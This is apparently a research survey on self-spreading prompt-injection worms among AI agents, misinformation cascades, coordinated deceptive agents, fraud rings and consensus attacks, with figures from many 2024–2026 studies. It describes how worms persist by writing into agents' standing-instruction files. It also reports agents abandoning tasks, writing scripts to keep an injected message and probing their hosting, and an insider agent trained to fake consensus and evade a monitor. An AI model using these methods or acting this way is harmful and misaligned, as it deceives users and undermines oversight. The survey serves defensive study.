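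The researchers searched for texts that would spread a given action, such as advertising a cryptocurrency or deleting a user's files. They had a language model rewrite candidates over many generations and kept those that spread furthest. Of the infected agents, 88% had stored the text in SOUL.md, a file that the harness inserts into the agent's standing instructions at every start. These agents infected the next one 55% of the time. Agents that had saved the text elsewhere did so only 17% of the time, mainly because they usually never brought the subject up.

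Overall, about half of all meetings led to a new infection. At that rate, a text would tend to spread exponentially if each infected agent met more than two clean ones, since growth requires more than $1/p$ contacts, where $p$ is the chance of infection per meeting. The rate depends heavily on agents being able to edit their own standing instructions, which not every real system allows.

### Worms that travel in shared files

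*Share-Borne AI Virus* simulates people who each have a private assistant, with its own memory and workspace, that acts only on that person's requests. The assistants cannot contact one another directly, but people share files, so Alice's assistant may write a report that Bob later asks his own assistant to summarise.

The attack starts with one poisoned file containing instructions for the assistant to remember a goal chosen by the attacker, and to put both the goal and the instructions into every file it later writes. The goals ranged from claiming that the user prefers Coca-Cola to repeatedly running the attacker's software. In the main version, the assistant must also send each new file to the attacker's server, which inserts a clean copy of the instructions and returns the file. The clean copy prevents the gradual loss that weakened the pasted chat messages. The attacker also gets a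 copy of each file sent, and 96% to 100% of infected assistants sent files to the server.

The researchers ran the attack in 36 simulated workplaces and social groups, which they call universes, with 3 to 12 people each. Every assistant ran on OpenClaw, and all the assistants in a universe used the same model. For each of four models, an AI agent tuned the wording of the attack on separate practice universes. The researchers then left that wording unchanged and ran each test universe twice.

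They measured breadth with FIF, the fraction of agents infected, and depth with $S(h)$, the probability that the attack reaches at least hop $h$. The first assistant to be infected by the poisoned file is hop 1, an assistant infected through a file that the first one wrote is hop 2, and so on. They also estimated $\hat p$, the chance that a chain continues for another hop:

$$\hat p = \frac{C}{C + F}$$

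$C$ is the number of successful steps beyond hop 1, added up over all runs, and $F$ is the number of chains that stopped by themselves. A chain that was still going when the simulation ended adds to $C$ but not to $F$. Suppose that two chains stop by themselves at hops 3 and 2, and the simulation ends while a third is at hop 4. Then $C$ is 6 ($2 + 1 + 3$) and $F$ is 2, so $\hat p$ is 6/8, or 0.75. If chains cut off by the end of the simulation were counted as failures, a short simulation would make the attack look weaker than it is. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 65 of 69 chains were cut off this way.

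| Model | Agents that kept the goal (FIF) | Agents that could also spread it | $S(1)$ | $S(2)$ | $S(4)$ | $\hat p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 80% | 57% | 24% | 0.71 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 78% | 67% | 44% | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 99% | 92% | 61% | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% | 100% | 93% | 76% | 0.98 |

Malicious instructions easily got into the first assistant with every model, but the models differed much more in later hops. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of chains that survive halves about every two hops, while 85% would survive to hop 7 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

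Limited exposure to infected files curbed the spread more than the assistants' resistance did. After reading an infected file, assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna adopted the attack's goal 69% of the time, and those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro adopted it every time. But only 18% to 55% of reads by clean assistants, depending on the model, involved an infected file, because infected assistants often left the attack out of what they wrote.

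Goals that would directly damage security, such as installing an attacker's access key, spread less well. With GPT-5.6 Luna, they reached hop 4 in 8% of runs, down from 24%, but 91% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents still adopted them.

### A few files cause most infections

The same researchers built three larger universes with 30 people each and planted three poisoned files in each. The attack reached 60% to 80% of agents with GPT-5.6 Luna and 90% to 100% with GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Agents infected early infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, and this average ($R$) fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out. These figures partly reflect the design, because the researchers arranged the file sharing so that outbreaks would neither die out nor trivially reach everyone.

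Individual agents again differed widely from the averages. More than half of infected agents (53%) infected no others, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of infections. Each of the three largest spreaders was the most widely read agent in its run. In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, a single file directly infected 14 agents over 41 time steps, and those agents passed the attack to others.

Files also make an outbreak hard to end. In another run, the first agent to read a poisoned file ignored the attack, but the file stayed in circulation and three other agents read it later. Those three and the agents downstream of them accounted for 25 of the run's 28 infections. Even after an infected assistant's memory is wiped, the next infected file can infect it again. The formula $R = kp$ leaves out infection through files because it counts only contacts between agents.

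The attack spreads much less without the attacker's server, because assistants have to reproduce it unaided. In a test without the server on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, only 21% of agents became fully infected, and the attack had a 30% chance of reaching hop 2. Surviving copies were mostly accurate, but infected assistants left the attack out of 32% of the files they wrote at the first hop and about 65% at the next two.

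Two features of the simulation favour the attacker. The attack's wording was tuned to the one model that every assistant used, whereas real colleagues may use different ones. The sequence of user requests was also fixed in advance, so no simulated user could notice the odd text in a report and stop sharing the report.

The attack seems to cost more against stronger models, but they don't rule it out. Finding effective wording took 109 trial runs and under $2 of calls to the target model for GPT-OSS-120B, but 4,002 runs and about $199 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers stopped searching on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, by which point the attack reached a second agent about 20% of the time. They expect that a longer search would have succeeded, as it did for Luna, which is plausible but untested. They did not try the attack on the strongest available assistants.

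### What agents will pass on

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a message's content also affects its spread in a team of six coding agents. One agent was infected from the start and could only send messages. It promoted either a fairly harmless cause, such as the welfare of whales, or a harmful one, such as the supremacy of AI over people. The researchers counted another agent as infected only if its final memory file clearly advocated the cause.

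Harmless causes spread more easily. In one run, agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped their coding tasks and began designing software to translate whale sounds. The AI-supremacy text infected agents based on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but had no effect on Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Some of the Gemini agents wrote scripts to keep the message in place, though they probed the cloud service that hosted them in only one of 20 trials.

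The infected agent was less successful when it could reach only one teammate, because that teammate rarely passed the cause on. This makes it harder for an attacker to reach a privileged agent deep inside an organisation.

In the virus chain, some texts' political messages changed as agents passed them on. A text about American dominance began as a claim that agents depended on American technology. Several hops later, it had become a note about depending on Linux and a common type of processor. It still spread just as well, but it had lost its political message. Most of the texts that kept their meaning included an instruction to copy them word for word. An infection count alone therefore doesn't show whether agents are still carrying out the attacker's goal.

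A model's overall ability did not predict its resistance. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the action texts as the smaller Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.6 refused even when the researchers wrote the text into its SOUL.md, and it warned the other agent. Agents with no task and no defined personality were the easiest to infect, while busy agents often failed to pass the text on. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions stopped the spread almost completely.

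### Attempts on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents, provides evidence from outside the laboratory. Injection attempts began early, with Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam counting 506 posts with prompt injections aimed at AI readers within 72 hours, according to *Share-Borne AI Virus*. *When Agents Talk* (2026) sorts the site's malicious activity into 74 classes and profiles two dedicated spam campaigns.

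*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that 18.4% of 39,026 Moltbook posts contained language that could prompt another agent to act. That figure is far too high as an estimate of attacks because the method counted posts with imperative wording, which would include harmless advice.

Papadopoulos and colleagues searched for text written to spread itself. Removing one large spam campaign from the 1.4 million posts made up to 18 March 2026 left about 700,000. They then used keyword filters and a language-model judge to identify about 2,000 attempts by some 400 authors, roughly 0.3% of the remaining posts.

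One study found no sustained spread from agent to agent. The most prominent attempt was a post inviting agents to post in a particular forum, append the full invitation to all their future posts and save this rule in memory. Seven accounts that posted at matching intervals produced most of the traffic. The text travelled at most one hop, and the few other agents that followed its instructions stopped soon after the seven accounts did.

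Crustafarianism, a mock religion on Moltbook, continued for a short time after its main promoter slowed down. Its installation command overwrote an agent's SOUL.md and memory, but fewer than ten of the posts repeating the command came from other agents. Human operators may also have spread it after reading about it elsewhere. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that activity on Moltbook rises and falls with the time of day in its operators' time zones, so people clearly have some influence on what happens there.

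*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) offers a possible reason for the failures. Agents in its dataset of 1.3 million posts ignored general guidance such as "stay on topic" until it became an explicit step in the checklist they execute. A post asking readers to copy it is only a suggestion, whereas the worms that spread well in the laboratory wrote themselves into files that agents treat as their own rules.

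Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried to evolve a text that would spread on a local imitation of Moltbook, but failed even with the methods that had worked for direct messages. The agents were more suspicious of social-media posts, unrelated posts competed for their attention, and any reposts were too diluted to infect other agents. The researchers achieved moderate spread only by adding conventional malware, and only on Gemini 3 Flash. Once an agent ran the attacker's installation script, the script overwrote SOUL.md, so the model no longer had to copy anything.

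## How does false information spread among honest agents?

A false claim, unlike a worm, can spread without any instruction to pass it on, because sharing relevant information is part of most agents' work. An agent that has read a false report of a supplier's bankruptcy will mention it when another agent asks about the supplier. The agent is honest in the sense that it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

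### How repetition starts to look like confirmation

Suppose one agent reads a forged notice that Norvik Paper is bankrupt and tells two others, and all three then mention it to a fourth. The fourth agent had put the chance of bankruptcy at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and it considers each report three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. Three independent reports would raise them to 27 to 9, or 75%. But all three reports come from the same notice, so the probability should still be 25%. To work this out, the fourth agent needs the messages to include the claim's original source, not just the statement that Norvik Paper is bankrupt.

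Discussion also makes agents less independent of one another. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, had three copies of a small open model debate test questions. For comparison, the copies also reconsidered the same questions alone for the same number of rounds. The researchers then estimated how many independent voters the three agents were worth:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{3}{1+2\rho}$$

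Here $\rho$ measures how strongly the agents' successes and failures coincide. It ranges from 0 when they err independently, so that three agents count as three voters, to 1 when they are always right or wrong together, so that three count as one. On questions they initially disagreed on, the agents counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate, depending on the model, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after thinking alone. A unanimous answer after debate was therefore hardly better evidence than one agent's answer.

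False information spreads among honest agents partly because they defer to their peers. Batra and colleagues made agents that were about to change their answers respond before writing any reasoning. After reading their peers' responses, agents had already settled on the new answer in 49% to 65% of cases, compared with 13% to 35% when they reconsidered alone. Much of the reasoning that followed seems to have justified a choice already made. A peer's argument influenced agents more than its answer alone, and its stated track record influenced them more than its status. A "professor" with a poor record influenced them less than a peer with no description. These preferences offer little protection, since a liar can invent both an argument and a track record.

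Agents in the experiment also gave the same text much more weight when it was labelled as their own previous answer instead of a peer's. An agent that saves a peer's claim among its own notes in persistent memory could therefore come to trust the claim more than it did at first, though the experiment didn't test stored notes.

### Does discussion correct the error?

An early experiment suggested that discussion can spread a false claim from one agent to honest ones. In *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024) put five agents in a chatroom for three rounds. They had edited one agent's weights to encode a false claim, for example that the baseball player Kenny Lofton plays football, and had trained it to argue with detailed evidence. Its instructions were as harmless as the other agents'. None of the honest agents gave the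 false answer before the discussion. Afterwards, 38% to 51% did on one set of facts and 22% to 43% on another, depending on the model, and the share grew with further rounds.

One model, Vicuna, accepted 48% of false answers stated without evidence and 87% of those backed by invented evidence. Larger groups resisted somewhat better. The share of honest agents that adopted the falsehood fell from 46% when there was one honest agent to 29% when there were nine. The honest agents may also have influenced the edited Vicuna agent, which gave the false answer 99% of the time alone but 63% of the time after the chat. These models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and were far weaker than current ones.

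*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) tests how misinformation spreads when no agent has a reason to deceive. Three agents debated a question for up to five turns, after one, two or all three of them had read a misleading passage. In a comparison group, the same number of agents read the passage, but all three answered separately and the majority answer won. Without this comparison, a debate with one misinformed agent would look robust simply because two agents outnumber one.

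A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while irrelevant text usually lowered it by 6 at most. When one of three agents was misinformed, debate was never significantly more accurate than voting separately, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points less accurate. A vote overrules the misinformed agent, but in a debate it can persuade another agent. When two or three agents were misinformed, debate was usually more accurate than voting, by up to 24 points, or 29 when the last speaker's answer was taken as the group's. Even so, debate among three misinformed agents was 16 to 45 points less accurate than a single agent that had not read the passage. The debates used only passages that two judge models had confirmed as misleading, so these figures are close to a worst case.

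The misinformed agent had more chances to change other agents' answers because it disagreed with them more often. When agents disagreed with it, they switched to its answer no more often than they switched to any other dissenter's. Its answer was adopted 24% to 62% of the time when it spoke last, compared with 0% to 17% when it spoke first. The effect of order may depend on the set-up, because speaking last weakened the falsehood for two of the three models in the chatroom experiment.

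Yu and colleagues tested groups in which a false claim could spread in more ways. Each group had one fabricator and five honest agents, each with a private memory and access to a simulated web. In every round, the agents searched the web, exchanged messages and updated their memories. Then the fabricator and any honest agent that had accepted its claim each published an article supporting it. The researchers tested 540 invented claims for ten rounds each. The table shows results for six of the ten models, averaged over three topologies.

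| Model | Accepted the claim when asked alone | Accepted it after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |

Honest agents in the same group tended to reach the same verdict on a claim. With Sonnet 5, 31.8% of the claims were accepted by all five honest agents, which implies that only about 5% of agents accepted the remaining claims. Conversation may not be the main reason for this agreement, because every agent searched the same web with the same query and saw the same top three results, and the communication topology made little difference to how many agents were convinced.

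The web also contained nothing that contradicted the claims, because they concerned invented things that the background pages never mentioned. Believing several articles about a new product isn't foolish under those conditions, but it can still lead to mistakes. Yu and colleagues cite a 2026 investigation in which paid services spread articles about a non-existent smart wristband across the real web, and several AI assistants recommended it. The lack of contrary evidence doesn't excuse every error, though, since the Qwen models accepted 82% of claims the researchers had classed as impossible. They accepted 98% of claims about commerce and 72% of those about mathematics, where an agent can often check a claim by reasoning.

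In all these experiments, some agents could in principle have known the answer or rejected the claim on their own. Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, tested a case where agents have to rely on each other. Five agents each saw part of an object's movements and had to work out where it ended up. When all five were honest, a majority chose the right place in 72.5% of runs. That fell to 14.2% when one of the two witnesses to the last move lied.

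About 85% of this gap appeared as soon as the agents read one another's testimony, before any discussion. Three rounds of discussion then strengthened whichever account was ahead. Correct majorities became 11 percentage points more common in the honest groups, and majorities for the liar's chosen place became 16 points more common in the groups with a liar. The most damaging lie was an invented later move. It need not contradict the honest witness, who may have left before the supposed move, so the group had little to check it against.

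The outcome thus depended largely on the evidence and knowledge agents started with. Discussion helped when good evidence already outweighed bad, or when agents' own knowledge contradicted what they had read, and it did harm when nothing countered a false account.

### After the source has gone

Silencing an agent that fabricates information does little to reduce acceptance of its claims. Yu and colleagues silenced the fabricator after round 5 but left its articles and the other agents' memories in place. Five rounds later, acceptance of the false claims had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility, in both small models they tested. Acceptance also stayed high in a variant where honest agents never published articles, so their articles were not essential to the spread. The fabricator's articles and the agents' memories seem to have been enough.

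In one of Yan and colleagues' tests on GPT-5.5, a witness gave false testimony and then left before the discussion. A majority of the remaining agents reached the right answer in 31% of runs, compared with 78% when the witness left no testimony. The honest agents kept citing the lie, and about 70% of those that cited it also believed it.

The false account also reached agents less directly than the true one. In the main experiment, Yan and colleagues traced each citation back through the messages that had carried it. By the last round, agents that relied only on the true testimony were on average 1.3 steps from the witness, while those that relied only on the false one were 2.7 steps away, and many of them were citing agents that had cited other agents.

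Stored conversations can carry a falsehood to a new setting. Ju and colleagues saved the chat logs in a searchable archive, where only one conversation in 1,000 concerned the false fact. Honest agents that later consulted the archive gave the false answer 27% to 51% of the time on one set of facts, even though the edited agent was no longer present.

In Yu and colleagues' simulation, correcting a specific false claim worked better than general warnings. A reminder to think independently reduced acceptance of false information from 84.4% to 79.7%, and labelling the background pages as official reduced it to 83.4%. Once the fabricator had stopped, adding refutations to the web reduced acceptance to 57.1%, and sending a correction to every agent reduced it to 27.8%. Both corrections require someone to know that the claim is false.

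General warnings worked better in Becker and colleagues' debates. When all three agents were misinformed, a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy under voting, and it did not measurably reduce accuracy when the passage was true. The difference may be that a sceptical agent can fall back on its own knowledge for an ordinary test question but not for an invented product.

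### A model of one stubborn agent

How far can a single agent move a group just by repeating itself? In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a model of how people's opinions change through discussion. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) gives its standard form, which for one agent is

$$x_i(t+1) = \theta_i\,x_i(0) + (1-\theta_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is agent $i$'s belief in a claim in round $t$, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). The weight $w_{ij}$ is the share of attention that agent $i$ gives agent $j$, and each agent's weights add up to 1. The stubbornness $\theta_i$ is the weight that agent $i$ keeps on its starting belief.

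Take ten agents that all hear one another. One always asserts a falsehood, so its belief stays at 1. The other nine start at 0 and give a weight of 0.3 to their starting view and 0.7 to the average of the other nine agents. Because the honest agents are all alike, they share a single belief $x$, and each hears one liar and eight honest colleagues:

$$x(t+1) = 0.3 \times 0 + 0.7 \times \frac{1 + 8x(t)}{9}$$

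Their belief rises to 0.078 in the first round, then to 0.126 and 0.156. It settles where another round would change nothing:

$$x = \frac{0.7\,(1+8x)}{9} \quad\Rightarrow\quad 3.4x = 0.7 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 0.21$$

The liar's own messages contribute 0.078 of this. The remaining 0.13, more than half, comes from honest agents hearing the falsehood from one another.

If the honest agents give no weight to their starting view, the equation becomes $x = (1+8x)/9$, and the only solution is $x = 1$. One agent out of ten then eventually converts all the others, though after ten rounds they are only at about 0.69. Even a small weight on the starting view prevents full conversion. With a weight of 0.1, the honest agents settle at 0.5.

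*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) applied the model to groups of language-model agents. In idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), Abedini gives the example of an open network where a company sets up its agent to steer the group's decisions. The agent argues persistently through the normal channels, without taking over the other agents or altering their instructions.

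Their version adds a second kind of resistance, the weight $\alpha_i$ that an agent gives to its own current belief:

$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\Big[\alpha_i b_i(t) + (1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij} b_j(t)\Big]$$

Here $b_i$ is the belief, $s_i$ the starting view and $\gamma_i$ the stubbornness. Setting $\alpha_i$ to 0 gives the earlier formula. If the honest agents in the example had an $\alpha$ of 0.5, they would settle at about 0.11 instead of 0.21. With no attachment to their starting view, they would still end at 1, but later, because reluctance to change one's mind only delays a takeover. Preventing one requires agents to keep giving weight to their original evidence.

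Abedini and colleagues also derived the conditions for a takeover. In the ten-agent example, the liar gets one-ninth (11%) of each honest agent's attention. If it were persuasive enough to get more than 34%, it would pull the group's average belief, including its own, above one half.

To test the equation, researchers had groups of four to eight agents discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds and report a probability for each option after every round. They gave one agent in each group a wrong answer to defend. The fitted equation explained 85% to 98% of the variation in reported beliefs across six language models. When fitted only to the first seven rounds, it still explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three.

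The fit is remarkably good for a linear formula, but the forecast is a fairly easy test. Beliefs in these groups usually settled in under ten rounds, so a forecast of no further change might also have done well. The formula also describes only the result, since the agents were not calculating averages.

The model also correctly predicted the effect of the attacker's position. On questions that groups of six answered correctly without an attacker, 33% of honest agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one when everyone could message everyone. The figure was 65% when the attacker was at the centre of a star network, where all messages passed through it, and 24% when it was at the edge.

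False information can spread even when no agent lies. According to *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), language models slightly distort beliefs when they put them into words, each model in its own way. In groups whose agents had no anchor for their beliefs, these distortions built up into a confident but wrong consensus, while anchored groups shifted little. Anchoring also makes agents stubborn, so they find it harder to agree or to learn from a colleague who is right. The paper's model of opinion change has no term for truth or for the quality of an argument, so a stubborn agent with the correct answer would have exactly as much influence as a stubborn liar.

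### The case for debate, and against it

The argument for letting agents debate is that they respond to one another's reasons and don't just average one another's opinions. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) credits Yilun Du and colleagues with first finding that several rounds of discussion improve language models' reasoning and factual accuracy. *MAD-Fact* (2025) describes a debate in which three agents began with the same wrong answer, then one reconsidered and the group reached the right one.

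*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) used a separate model to rate the arguments in debates about logic puzzles. Agents that followed highly rated arguments reached the correct answer more than 90% of the time, while most of the models that ignored them were correct less than 55% of the time. Ju, Wang and colleagues found in *Investigating the Robustness of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Knowledge Conflicts* that a moderate amount of conflicting knowledge helped a group, but that performance fell sharply when there was too much.

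Much of the apparent benefit of debate may come from having several answers to choose from. *Minority Sentinel* cites work by Choi and colleagues, who found no significant difference in accuracy between agents that debated and agents that answered independently when both groups combined their answers in the same way. Batra and colleagues found that debate beat a simple vote by about one percentage point for two models and by an uncertain amount for the third. Agents were 3 to 7 percentage points more likely to all agree on a wrong answer after debating than after reflecting alone.

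In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents in teams of identical models with 7 to 8 billion parameters adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time. Letting each agent check its own work was at least as accurate as debate and used less than half as many tokens. It is unclear whether these results hold for much stronger models.

Conformity is harmful only when the majority is wrong. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) measured how often agents conformed to wrong and correct majorities in ordinary debates between copies of Qwen3-8B. Agents in a correct minority gave in to a wrong majority in 23% to 51% of cases, depending on the test, and agents in a wrong minority moved to a correct majority in 65% to 79%. A wrong majority was therefore still a risk, although it persuaded agents less often than a correct one did. A method that regulates how the agents debate reduced harmful conformity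 to between 12% and 18% while raising helpful conformity to between 82% and 95%.

Some of the disagreement about debate comes from the choice of task. Most of the experiments with negative results use questions that every agent sees in full, so a vote can capture most of the benefit of debate without letting errors spread. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, no group had a majority with the right answer before the agents shared their information, so a vote without communication would have failed every time. Many working systems resemble this case because they divide documents and tools among specialist agents. These agents have to communicate, and they need a way to distinguish first-hand reports from relayed ones.

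Scepticism alone doesn't provide that knowledge. When Yan and colleagues added three observers who joined the discussion but had seen nothing, majorities for the liar's chosen place became 90% less common. Correct majorities also became rarer, because the groups more often reached no verdict. That may be an acceptable result for a bank transfer, since a delayed payment is usually easier to put right than a stolen one.

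## What changes when the sources of a falsehood coordinate?

A careful agent checks a surprising claim against a second source, but an attacker who controls several sources can supply that confirmation too. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) distinguishes a seeded attack, in which one compromised agent introduces a false claim, from a coordinated attack, in which two agents make matching false claims so that the group appears to agree.

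In the earlier example, three agents repeated one forged notice about Norvik Paper, and anyone who traced their reports would have found the single origin. A coordinating attacker can give each report its own origin, such as a post by a supposed creditor, an email from a supposed former employee and a fake court register. Provenance records would then point to three different places, without showing that one person controls them all. An agent that treated the three reports as independent evidence would become far too sure of the bankruptcy. Yang and colleagues call this problem loss of independence.

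### Three false sources among ten agents

The opinion formula from the previous section gives a rough idea of the effect. Keep the ten agents and the same weights, but let three of them assert the falsehood. Each of the seven honest agents now hears three liars and six honest colleagues, so their shared belief settles where

$$x = \frac{0.7\,(3+6x)}{9} \quad\Rightarrow\quad 4.8x = 2.1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 0.44$$

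With one false source, the honest agents settled at 0.21. If the three liars each pushed a different falsehood and rejected the other two falsehoods, the honest agents would settle at only about 0.15 on each.

The formula may understate the effect because it only averages opinions. An agent that weighs evidence, as in the Norvik example, multiplies the odds with each report that seems independent.

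### Confirmation built from true statements

Coordinated sources can mislead an agent without lying. In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) steered agents towards chosen conclusions using only true posts. One model drafts a story from real news reports, a second cuts it into posts and orders them, and a third checks that each post is true and that the series suggests the conclusion. Separate accounts then publish the posts. In one case, the posts described police around a café in Sydney, hostages at the windows and a count of 13 people. The reading agent concluded that there were 13 hostages, though none of the posts identified the 13 people.

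*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), a larger version of the study, used 1,090 rumours, defined as claims that the posts did not establish, whether or not they were true. Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of them. Asking five copies of a model helped little, as the majority still accepted 60% to 75% of the rumours, depending on the model group. A judge that read both the posts and the five copies' reports accepted 58% to 70%.

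On one event, acceptance was 77% with the full procedure and 27% when a single agent wrote the posts from one prompt. This compares ways of writing the posts, so it doesn't measure how much the separate accounts added.

Hu and colleagues also built a monitor that checks whether any single post would establish the claim or whether the posts only make it plausible. It flagged 91% of the attack feeds and 4% of ordinary feeds about the same events. But when the researchers used the same procedure to promote claims that were not rumours, the monitor found direct support in only 39% of the feeds, so it would also cast doubt on many sound claims.

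### A fraud ring on a simulated platform

*When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of what coordination adds. Its simulation of a social platform had 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters, and drew on 28 kinds of online fraud, from fake investments to fake charities. The fraudsters attracted attention with public posts, built trust in private messages and then asked for money.

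The victims were also language-model agents. Qwen-2.5-32B, a mid-sized model from 2024, played the users, each with an age, a gender and a personality. The results may not transfer to people and are more relevant to whether agents can be defrauded.

When DeepSeek-R1 played the fraudsters, they defrauded 17% of users if they had no private channel for sharing information and planning together, and 41% if they had one. With the channel, the share of private conversations that ended in fraud rose from 35% to 60%. Both conditions had the same ten fraudsters with the same goal, so the difference is due to the channel.

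Persuasive private messages alone weren't enough for large-scale fraud. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 77% of its private conversations but defrauded only 17% of users. DeepSeek-R1 was far more active in public, which kept its posts near the top of users' feeds. Its agents also supported one another. An accomplice commented on 15% of their posts, and 41% of the victims they contacted heard from at least two agents. For the less successful DeepSeek-V3, these figures were 9% and 6%.

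Fraudsters also succeeded more often in longer conversations. DeepSeek-R1's success rate was 11% after five rounds and 60% after forty. The choice of model for the victims mattered even more. DeepSeek-V3 defrauded 11% of users when Qwen-2.5-32B played them, 4% when a larger Qwen model did, and 1% when DeepSeek-V3 itself did. The 41% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often current models would be defrauded.

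Ten fraudsters defrauded 12% of 100 users, 7.5% of 200 and 1.4% of 500. That is 12, 15 and 7 victims, so much of the decline in the rate reflects the larger population. When the researchers scaled up both groups tenfold, the fraudsters took longer but eventually reached a similar share of users.

The researchers tested three defences against DeepSeek-V3:

| Defence | Users defrauded | Private conversations ending in fraud |
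|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 45.8% |
| Warning labels on posts and in chats | 10% | 50.0% |
| A monitor that bans suspicious accounts | 3% | 6.7% |
| All users warn one another | 2% | 12.5% |

Banning and mutual warnings clearly worked. The monitor caught about three-quarters of the fraudsters and banned no innocent users, and mutual warnings worked almost as well when only half of the users took part. The effect of warning labels is less certain. Different parts of the study report 11%, 12% and 15% for what appears to be the same undefended set-up, so a fall from 15% to 10% could be chance. Ren and colleagues interpret the rise from 45.8% to 50% as a sign that the fraudsters adapted to the labels. But the 45.8% probably comes from only about 24 conversations, with 11 victims, so one more success would account for the rise.

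### Insiders in groups that must agree

A single insider may be able to disrupt a small group without accomplices. In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed three honest agents and one insider on a line numbered from 0 to 20. The honest agents had ten rounds to gather at one position. They succeeded in 95% of games without an attacker, 86% when the insider only had instructions to prevent agreement, and 83% when the researchers had trained it to do so.

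Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory, later built a much stronger insider in *Persuasion from Within*. They trained a small model on logs of earlier discussions to imitate the honest agents, then trained the insider against it. In the line game, with a different model playing the honest agents, this insider cut the rate of agreement from 46% to 14%, while an insider given only instructions cut it to 32%.

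The insider was also effective in debates about exam questions, where the honest agents' accuracy fell from 69% to 25%. It drafted several messages each round and sent the one that the imitation predicted would work best. A monitoring model identified the insider in only 13% of debates, and it wrongly accused an agent in 20.5% of debates that had no insider.

The insider learned, among other techniques, to announce that the group had already agreed on the wrong answer. A single agent can therefore fake a consensus. Ju and colleagues did not test several insiders working together, so their combined effect is unknown.

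Three existing defences that filter or limit what agents receive raised accuracy under attack to only 32–46%. Training the honest agents on examples of the attack raised it to 69%, but the researchers did not then retrain the insider to attack these agents.

### What the Byzantine bound guarantees

Four members are the smallest group that can be guaranteed to agree when one of them is a traitor. In the early 1980s, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport studied groups with Byzantine faults, meaning members that may behave in any way at all, including telling different members different things. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, give the result for groups in which everyone can reliably message everyone else. An algorithm that guarantees agreement among $n$ members despite $f$ such faults exists if and only if

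$$n \ge 3f + 1$$

Ten agents can therefore tolerate three faults, while nine can tolerate only two.

A group of three cannot tolerate one faulty member. Suppose C tells A to pay an invoice, and B reports that C said not to. Either C gave two different orders or B is lying, and A cannot tell which because it receives the same messages in both cases. If C had signed its orders, an honest B could prove its report by showing A the signed message. The bound therefore applies to unsigned messages, and groups that sign their messages can tolerate more faults.

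The theorem guarantees that the honest members end up with the same value and, in the standard version, that they keep any value they all start with. But it doesn't guarantee that the value is true. If all ten agents believe the same forged invoice, none of them is faulty in the theorem's sense, and they will all agree to pay the fraudster.

The guarantee also fails if more than $f$ members are faulty. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the standard model assumes a fixed, known number of faulty members, but the number of compromised agents can grow as an infection spreads.

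When agents are copies of one model, a falsehood can fool all of them or none. Suppose a forged document has a 10% chance of fooling each of ten agents. If their errors are independent, it fools more than three of them only 1.3% of the time. If they are copies that always respond alike, it fools all ten 10% of the time. Real copies fall between these two cases, and mixing different models may make the agents' errors less alike.

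The theorem establishes only that a suitable algorithm exists, and agents that simply talk to one another may not follow one. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to agree on a number that one of them had proposed at the start. Without attackers, the groups succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. The study used two models, and telling agents running the larger one that attackers might be present reduced their success rate from 75% to 59%. Real attackers mostly prevented agreement and rarely led the group to an invalid number. Both models were small, so stronger ones may do better.

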